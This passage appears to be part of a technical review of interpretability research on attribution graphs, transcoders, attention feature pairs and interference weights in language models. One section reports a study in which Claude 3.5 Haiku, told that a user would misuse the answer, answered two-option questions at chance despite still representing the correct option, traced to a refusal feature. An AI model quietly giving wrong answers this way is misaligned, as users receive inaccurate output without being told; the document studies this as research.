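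The researchers checked the graph by reversing the sign of every activation in one group of features in the original model. They kept the attention patterns fixed and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph predicts. These experiments support the individual links, but because the attention patterns were fixed, they can't reveal effects that work by changing where the heads attend.

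### What happens to the interference weights

An attribution graph includes only the features that are active on its prompt. The 10 million features of the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model form about 50 trillion pairs. A ten-token prompt has about 880 active features, which form at most 390,000 pairs, so the graph can include at most about one pair in 130 million.

This step removes most interference weights without anyone having to identify them. Pruning then removes many of the weak edges between features that happen to be active together.

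The interference that remains affects what the network computes on the prompt. For the French recipe in the pentagon network, an attribution graph would still show the two edges behind the false "legal contract" reading, and they would look like any other edges. The graph also doesn't help with weights on other prompts, so a description that holds for all inputs still needs a way to separate real weights from interference.

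### Explaining attention patterns with pairs of features

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen's team suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the heads attend to, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are frozen. The graph shows what a head moves from one token to another, but not why it attends to that token. On some prompts, working out where to attend is most of the computation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name.

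Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this choice. Before softmax, the score that a head gives to token j from token i is (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ_p Σ_q f_p g_q · (Q v_p) · (K v_q), plus terms for constants and errors

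Here f_p is the activation of feature p on the query token i, and g_q is the activation of feature q on the key token j. A feature direction v_p on the query side can raise or lower the score, depending on which features are active on the key token.

For the second "Aunt", the heads that copied "Sally" tended to attend both to any name and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers weakened the features for aunts' and uncles' names on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the simplest induction heads, the QK circuit matches a repeated token, but here it also used the meaning of the name.

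The researchers also wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge, which is hard to work out with transcoders. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so it can cross five layers in 13⁵ ways, or about 370,000. Kamath's team reduced this to single steps by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. Each edge then divides into a part for each head, a part for the MLP layer and a part that stays in the stream. But the MLP part is again a gradient that may hold only for one input, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The team accepted this because the alternatives they tried left larger errors.

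Pairs of features explain an attention head's score for one token at a time, but after softmax, the attention each token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A complete explanation would therefore also have to cover why the head did not attend to other tokens. The method computes the scores for all tokens, but finding the important negative ones still takes manual inspection.

### Why a model picks the wrong answer after a harmful request

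Kamath's group also examined multiple-choice questions, such as one about the year the Second World War ended. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "correct answer" are active on the right option. Certain heads attend to that option and carry its letter forward when the "correct answer" features interact with query-side features that signal that a multiple-choice answer is needed.

In preliminary work that Anthropic published in November 2025, Goel and colleagues used this mechanism to study an odd failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they were included.

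The researchers considered three explanations. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, which is evidence against the first explanation, that the model no longer represents the right answer as correct. The heads that select the answer had already stopped attending reliably to the right option, which suggests that the error did not come from a later layer reversing a correct choice. The remaining explanation was a problem with the heads' attention scores. On the query side, the researchers found a feature that is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature lowers the score of tokens on which features for harmful content are active.

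With invented numbers, suppose the query side has "answer needed" at 2 and "refuse and redirect" at 1, while the right option has "correct answer" at 3 and "harmful content" at 2. If the weight is 0.5 for the first pair and −1.2 for the second, and the other pairs contribute nothing, the score is

2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 × (−1.2) = 3 − 2.4 = 0.6

A wrong option with a score of 0.8 would then receive more attention. Without the refusal feature, the right option would score 3 and receive much more attention than the wrong one.

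Suppressing this single refusal feature in the real model restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, but its interaction with the feature for harmful content was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

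The refusal feature clearly matters, but this account only partly explains what triggers it. Strengthening the harmful-content feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. If the account were complete, suppressing that feature on the right option should also help, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm in many layers and with several features, and they found that error terms also interact with the refusal feature.

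### Open tools and replacements for attention

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for several open models with the open-source library circuit-tracer and view them on the website Neuronpedia. Training the transcoders takes the most compute, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training the cross-layer kind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images and text, and applies the same edge formula.

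*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changes the transcoder by letting all layers draw on a shared budget of active features, so layers that need more can use more. With 360 active features per token, the share of influence that reached the output without passing through an error term was 0.04 higher than when each layer had its own budget. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether learned features are needed, arguing that many of them closely match individual neurons.

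Attention has proved harder to replace. Kamath's method explains the scores of the original heads, but one head may do several jobs, and several heads may share one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, point out that a head's attention pattern can then mislead a tracer, because part of it serves other features. Their replacement, Lorsa, does for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. It imitates the layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

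zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_v · xⱼ), output = zᵢ w_o

For each token, only the small heads with the largest z contribute. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 original heads in each layer, and 128 are active at once. Groups of small heads still share Q and K matrices, because performance dropped when the researchers made those matrices much smaller. About a quarter of the small heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads.

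He and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

The same team later combined Lorsa with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. Neuronpedia can now generate attribution graphs from these models for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The graphs have separate nodes for attention, each with a list of the feature pairs that contribute most to where it attends.

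Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, leave the heads as they are and look for small subspaces in which queries and keys align to produce high scores. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a more drastic option, which is to train GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Averaged over ten graphs, the modified model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the ordinary model to cover 90% of the attribution.

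## Do attribution graphs show the computation the network performs?

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but the network may reach the answer by other steps. Suppose a network computes B = A and then C = 2B, while its replacement computes B = A and C = 2A. Both give the same B and C for every input. But if a researcher sets B to zero, C falls to zero in the network and stays at 2A in the replacement.

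A replacement can therefore match a network in three ways:

- **Outputs:** it predicts the same next token.
- **Activations:** it produces the same vectors at every layer along the way.
- **Interventions:** when a researcher makes the same change in both, the later activations change in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement between the replacement model and the network under interventions. The local replacement model matches the network's outputs and activations by construction, so one can learn about the transcoder only by removing the error terms or intervening.

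### How much the error terms carry

Without error terms, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the network on about 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen's team had picked tokens that the network predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the transcoder probably matches the network more often on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, despite having three times as many features.

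Error terms also limit how far back a trace can go. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. In one example, it was 0.61 for the graph built with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the graph built with separate transcoders for each layer. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms. The two graphs had almost equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78.

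The two measures differ because losses compound along a path. If error terms supply 20% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps (0.8 × 0.8). At 22% per step, only 37% remains after four steps. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage here may therefore come from its shorter paths, which are an improvement only if the network's own computation takes equally few steps.

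Error terms contain some concepts for which the transcoder has no feature, especially in unusual text. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. More speculatively, error terms may also contain half-finished features, which the network builds over several layers and a learned dictionary detects only once they are complete. As *CLT-Forge* notes, training minimises reconstruction error as a stand-in for the replacement score, even though a small error in a direction that later features depend on can do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

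### What interventions have confirmed

In an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers suppressed features for Texas and added features for California, and the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical critique of replacement models, grants that such checks are somewhat independent of the replacement model. The features come from the transcoder, but the researchers observe the effect in the original network, so a misleading replacement model would tend to make predictions that fail there.

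A check on a single edge is much less independent. If feature A writes in a direction that feature B reads, and the attention patterns are frozen, then suppressing A must lower B as a matter of arithmetic. Ameisen's team acknowledge this and say the informative test is whether the effect reaches a third feature, C. In the acronym example, suppressing "Digital" weakened both the features for its initial and the features for "DA", and the effect on "DA" was therefore the more informative result.

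In broader tests on 20 prompts, the same team removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. *DifFRACT* reports comparable agreement from a related test on the image generator FLUX.1, using separate transcoders.

Agreement was poorer when the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the network and compared all the downstream effects. One layer later, the two resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and the effects differed far more in size than in direction. Agreement was slightly worse with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the sizes differ because the local model holds fixed the factors by which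 the network rescales its residual stream.

Many case studies could still succeed because their interventions were coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed. Such an experiment can show that a group of features matters and in which direction it moves the output, but it doesn't test the graph's more detailed predictions.

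The result can also depend heavily on which transcoder the researchers use. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic finding about how a model plans rhymes by applying the same steering procedure to several open models. With one family of cross-layer transcoders, the probability of the intended new output reached 0.48 to 0.85. With another, it never exceeded 0.000005. The results varied with the transcoder rather than the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the sensitivity of these circuits to choices such as the training data as an open question.

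### A feature for an input the network never memorised

Some of these failures may come from the sparsity penalty, which rewards a transcoder for using few features whether or not the network works that way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The network returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

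A transcoder trained on random, sparse inputs finds these neurons easily. Olah then made one particular input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an additional feature for it:

ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

This feature writes to the first three outputs at once. Nothing in the network corresponds to it, but it lets the transcoder handle the repeated input with one active feature instead of three. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the feature equals 1 on the repeated input and 0 if only one or two of the three values are 1.

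When x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) if only the memorising feature is active. An attribution graph for this input would show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the network each depends on one. How strongly such features formed depended on the product of the repeated input's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

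Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output of a layer changes with each input. For the three inputs here, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature gives a table full of ones. So Olah added a penalty on the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. The memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three individual inputs were still slightly inaccurate.

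Olah presents this as a preliminary result and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can improve the match artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still change the Jacobian. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable under superposition. If the network spreads a feature over ten neurons, the network's Jacobian also contains traces of other features those neurons help to represent, which don't matter for the current input.

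*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has since measured this kind of agreement in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy single neurons, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05. That is a poor score for features that researchers use as steps in a computation, although the measure covers only the effects of very small changes, and a similarity of 1 may be the wrong target because of the blurring that Olah describes.

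Easily interpreted features are only weak evidence that an attribution graph shows the network's computation. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Transcoders do compare well with autoencoders when the right answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. A transcoder's learned vectors were on average 52.6% closer to the true ones, by cosine similarity, than an autoencoder's.

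### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Because its features can write to all later layers, a cross-layer transcoder can compute both B and C directly from A, even if the network computes B from A and then C from B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows this happening in a network that its authors built by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and its output should be on only if a differs from b and c differs from d. It works in two steps:

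1. Four neurons in the first layer look for differences. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), another does the same with a and b swapped, and the remaining two treat c and d in the same way. Each pair that differs activates one of the four, with the value 1.
2. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four each recognise one of the four inputs that turn the output on, and the other four detect matching pairs. Separate transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the second step.

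The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's write directions. This length is 1 for a feature that writes to one layer with length 1, and √2, or about 1.41, for a feature that writes to two layers with length 1 each. Two separate features would have a total length of 2, so adding a second write direction increases the penalty less than adding a second feature. The tanh in the penalty makes the increase from a second write direction even smaller.

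One proposed fix is to penalize each layer's write direction separately, so that both options incur the same penalty. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this had little effect on how the active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but not the short ones.

The hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is much more practical there than for language. The evidence from real models is suggestive. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with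 "sell". With separate transcoders, the graph combined features for forms of "sell" with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. With the cross-layer transcoder, the answer depended almost directly on features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text.

The verb features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". But nobody knows the true circuit, and separate transcoders may add false steps, and cross-layer ones may omit real ones. Ameisen's team had noticed a similar discrepancy in their Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder showed none of these interactions. The team wrote that if the network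 does the same, the cross-layer version is unfaithful.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary observation from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

### Features that are too narrow, and features that are off

A transcoder can also divide the network's signals in the wrong places. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some. Features in larger transcoders tended to be even narrower. Because of this problem, called feature splitting, a mechanism that the network uses on all twelve prompts would appear in the graphs as several mechanisms unless a researcher recognised the pieces and grouped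 them.

A related problem is feature absorption. Suppose a network represents both "elephant" and "animal", and both are active on a text about elephants. A learned dictionary can use one fewer active feature by adding the "animal" direction to its elephant feature and leaving its animal feature off. As *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* explains, this doesn't make the reconstruction worse, because an elephant is always an animal. But the attribution graph for that text then has no "animal" node, so everything the network does with animals in general looks like a special rule for elephants.

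Matryoshka autoencoders are one attempted remedy. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations alone, which should preserve general features. The remedy is probably incomplete, because *Broken Latents* found absorption even in toy autoencoders with only one learned feature, so small dictionaries can have the problem too. The extent of the problem in transcoders is less clear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that neither splitting nor absorption appeared in its transcoders by default.

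Even with perfect features, a graph that includes only active ones would miss some causes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 3 from the form of the question and −2.5 from the name "Michael Jordan". The sum is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature is off and doesn't appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because it is off. Ameisen's team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", whose name doesn't suppress them. This method works if the researcher already suspects what to vary. Searching tens of millions of inactive features without a hypothesis remains an open problem.

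### A test on a known circuit

Another way to check a graph is to trace a computation that researchers have already worked out by other methods. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for the way GPT-2 Small completes a range of years. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons in the model that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time with an average of 79 active features. Its researchers then built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined the features with the strongest edges to the most likely answers.

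Many of the features were relevant. The one with the strongest edge to "18" tends to be active just before the larger numbers in a series of dates, including one in Roman numerals. The researchers found it without the laborious experiments of the original study. But when they varied the starting year, the feature still promoted years above about 60, so it would support "62" as a continuation of 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even years after odd ones and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

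The results were less clear than those based on neurons. The graph may not be the only reason, because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, using a method designed for neurons that write only once. The replication supports using these graphs to find candidate features quickly, but it gives less reason to trust the algorithm those features seem to form.

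### Do connections help to predict interventions?

If a transcoder's connections describe the network, knowing them should help researchers predict the effect of changing a feature. Anthropic published a small test of this in its May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. The test began with two features that usually respond to the word "green" and were both active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect on the answer. The second feature was connected to features for colour codes on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

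They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and a random order would average 0.5.

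| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen features that those descriptions don't distinguish. Adding the connections helped, but not enough for reliable predictions. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for a random order. Ten groups are also too few to measure the improvement precisely.

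The test also did not use attribution graphs. The researchers ranked the later features by their virtual weight from the earlier feature, adjusted for how often the two are active together across many texts. The result is therefore evidence that the transcoder's general connections carry some information about the network's behaviour. A graph for the specific prompt might be more or less informative.

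## Can spurious connections be separated from working ones across all inputs?

Without a correction like the one in Anthropic's May 2026 test, the virtual weights of a large transcoder are hard to use. In an 18-layer model, the Anthropic team that introduced attribution graphs listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few connected it to sensible features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The team then examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

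An attribution graph leaves such pairs out automatically, but a global circuit needs another way to tell which pairs matter.

### Four cheap scores

The loss definition of interference suggests a direct test: remove each virtual weight and measure the loss. But the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Transcoders already have tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions. They therefore considered four scores that need only the weights and some statistics on when features are active:

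size = |V|

frequency = P(aₛ > 0 and aₜ > 0)

ERA = V · E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

TWERA = V · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here V is the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, aₛ and aₜ are their activations, and E is an average over a large body of text. The term 1(aₜ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise.

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average contribution to the target through the residual stream, over tokens where the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used a score of this kind. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. It also divides by the target's average activation, so a rare target isn't at a disadvantage.

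The scores can disagree completely. Suppose a source feature is active on 5% of tokens, always with value 2. Target A is never active on those tokens. Target B is active on 1% of tokens, always together with the source. Target C is active on 20% of tokens, including all those where the source is active. Each target has a constant value when active.

| Target | Size | Frequency | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
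| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1% | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Ranking by size puts A first, although that connection never has an effect. Ranking by frequency or ERA puts C first because C is active so often. Ranking by TWERA puts B first because the source contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to B whenever B is active.

When the Anthropic team sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. TWERA removed large interference weights, but it also moved some extremely small weights near the top, which means the activation statistics largely determined the ranking. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the score depend on the dataset and limits its reliability as a description of the weights.

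ERA and TWERA also handle inhibition badly. In the earlier example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the name "Michael Jordan" kept a "can't answer" feature switched off. The scores count only tokens where the target is active, so a source that always switches its target off scores zero, just like a useless connection. Both scores also miss everything that attention heads carry between tokens, because they include only the signal that stays in one token's stream.

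### How well the scores find real weights

Olah's group tested the four scores on toy networks, where they could measure the effect of every weight. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and plotted precision against recall for each score. Precision is the share of selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that are selected.

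They doubted that recall was the right goal, because losing some real weights does far more damage than losing others. So they also plotted precision against the total loss effect of the selected weights, and the results were much more promising. A score that takes little compute can therefore miss many real weights and still find most of the ones that matter. But this total only adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it doesn't show how well a network would work with only the selected weights.

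*Matryoshka attribution* repeated the comparison on a close copy of the 128-feature toy network and added methods that learn the scores. Its own method gives every virtual weight a trainable score S and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number k, the number of weights to keep.
2. Multiply each weight by a mask σ(S + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant c makes the masks add up to k.
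3. Run the network with the masked weights and measure the loss.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss.

Because k keeps changing, the scores have to give a good ranking for circuits of every size. The comparison also included expected gradients, which average a weight's gradient over random points between its normal value and zero. This method is related to the integrated gradients used for patching.

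Both methods did far better than the four scores that take little compute. They identified the weights that affect the loss almost as well as measuring each effect directly. Expected gradients was best at finding the weights of the circuit that the network was trained to imitate. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked weights and ran the network, one version of the Matryoshka method gave the best results. At some sizes, the loss was lower than for the full network, as one would expect if the method had removed harmful interference.

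But learned scores need one trainable number per virtual weight, which is impractical for the trillions of feature pairs in a large transcoder. The scores that take less compute therefore remain useful for large models, even though they performed poorly here.

### A global circuit for addition

Another way to remove interference is to study only features that matter for a narrow task. The Anthropic team took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs. Most connections between them made sense without correction for activation statistics.

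The connections formed a circuit with three kinds of features. "Add" features detect a property of one number, such as ending in 6. "Lookup" features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. A "sum" feature promotes answers with a certain property, such as ending in 5, and receives input from every matching lookup feature, including those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

A little algebra explains the middle step. If a feature reads the two numbers directly, its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. It follows that

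input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the feature is above its threshold for both sums on the left, it must also be above that threshold for at least one on the right, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

The team tested a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt for 36 + 59. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The intervention evidently disrupts the last digit, but the circuit doesn't always predict the exact answer.

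Addition is unusually easy to study because a researcher can list every possible input and plot when each feature is active. Even so, the team mislabelled several features when they relied on text examples. For instance, they labelled a 6 + 9 lookup feature as one that detects sums ending in 5. Most language model tasks have no complete list of inputs, and the team found the model's global connections difficult to understand in most other areas.

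### Every virtual weight in a small transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in August 2026, tried to sort real weights from interference in a whole network. The researchers trained a transformer with one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its MLP layer has 1,024 neurons, which the researchers replaced with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied out every path through the residual stream. The result is a network with about 331 million virtual weights in six families:

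| Family | What each weight connects | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | The current token or its position to the score of a possible next token | 21 million |
| Tokens → features | The current token or its position to a transcoder feature | 21 million |
| Features → logits | A transcoder feature to the score of a possible next token | 17 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to the score of a possible next token | 84 million |
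| Tokens → OV → features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 84 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, through the attention score that one head gives the pair | 105 million |

With an error term for the transcoder, the expanded network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. In a one-layer network, the tokens at both ends are known exactly, so any interference in the weights that run directly from tokens to logits can't be caused by a faulty transcoder.

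The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that feeds a single logit,

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model has practically ruled the token out or is practically certain of it. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if other paths always outvote it.

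Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed. For weights that feed a single logit, the change on one token is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(the target token comes next)

Suppose the token "IN" has a weight of 3 to a token with a predicted probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 2 to another with a predicted probability of 0.2. Each time "IN" occurs, the first weight adds ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045 to the sum used to compute its effectiveness, while the second adds ½ × 4 × 0.16 = 0.32, about 700 times as much. If the first token never follows "IN", removing its weight always lowers the loss slightly, so the weight is harmful. Removing the second weight raises the loss by 1.81 if its token comes next and lowers it by 0.19 otherwise, so that weight helps on average only if its token follows "IN" more than about 9.5% of the time.

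Like the second weight, most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed about a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a sample of weights. Effectiveness took much less computation, and they calculated it for all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens.

### "IN" and "utions"

The training text included academic papers with titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

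In the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Training would not favor such a weight if it could set each virtual weight separately. The researchers attribute the weight to the narrow residual stream and describe it as the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring the effect on the loss.

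Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer near the top, and "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

Large virtual weights can be helpful. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness rather than size hardly changes their order.

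A third feature, which responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, falls between these cases. Its largest raw weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks the Arabic tokens lower, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights from the current token's side come from positions in the text, but position signals arriving through attention nearly cancel them, so these weights are weak evidence that the feature detects where a line break occurs. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Line breaks and spaces attend to similar pieces of code and receive similar input from them, but because of the negative weights, a space would need more input to activate the feature. ERA and TWERA tend to miss this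 kind of inhibition. Effectiveness can detect it because the researchers recalculated whether a feature would be active without a given weight that feeds it.

### How many weights can go?

Across the whole network, the most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights of moderate effectiveness were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the least effective did almost nothing. No clear gap separated these groups, so there was no natural cutoff between them.

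The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

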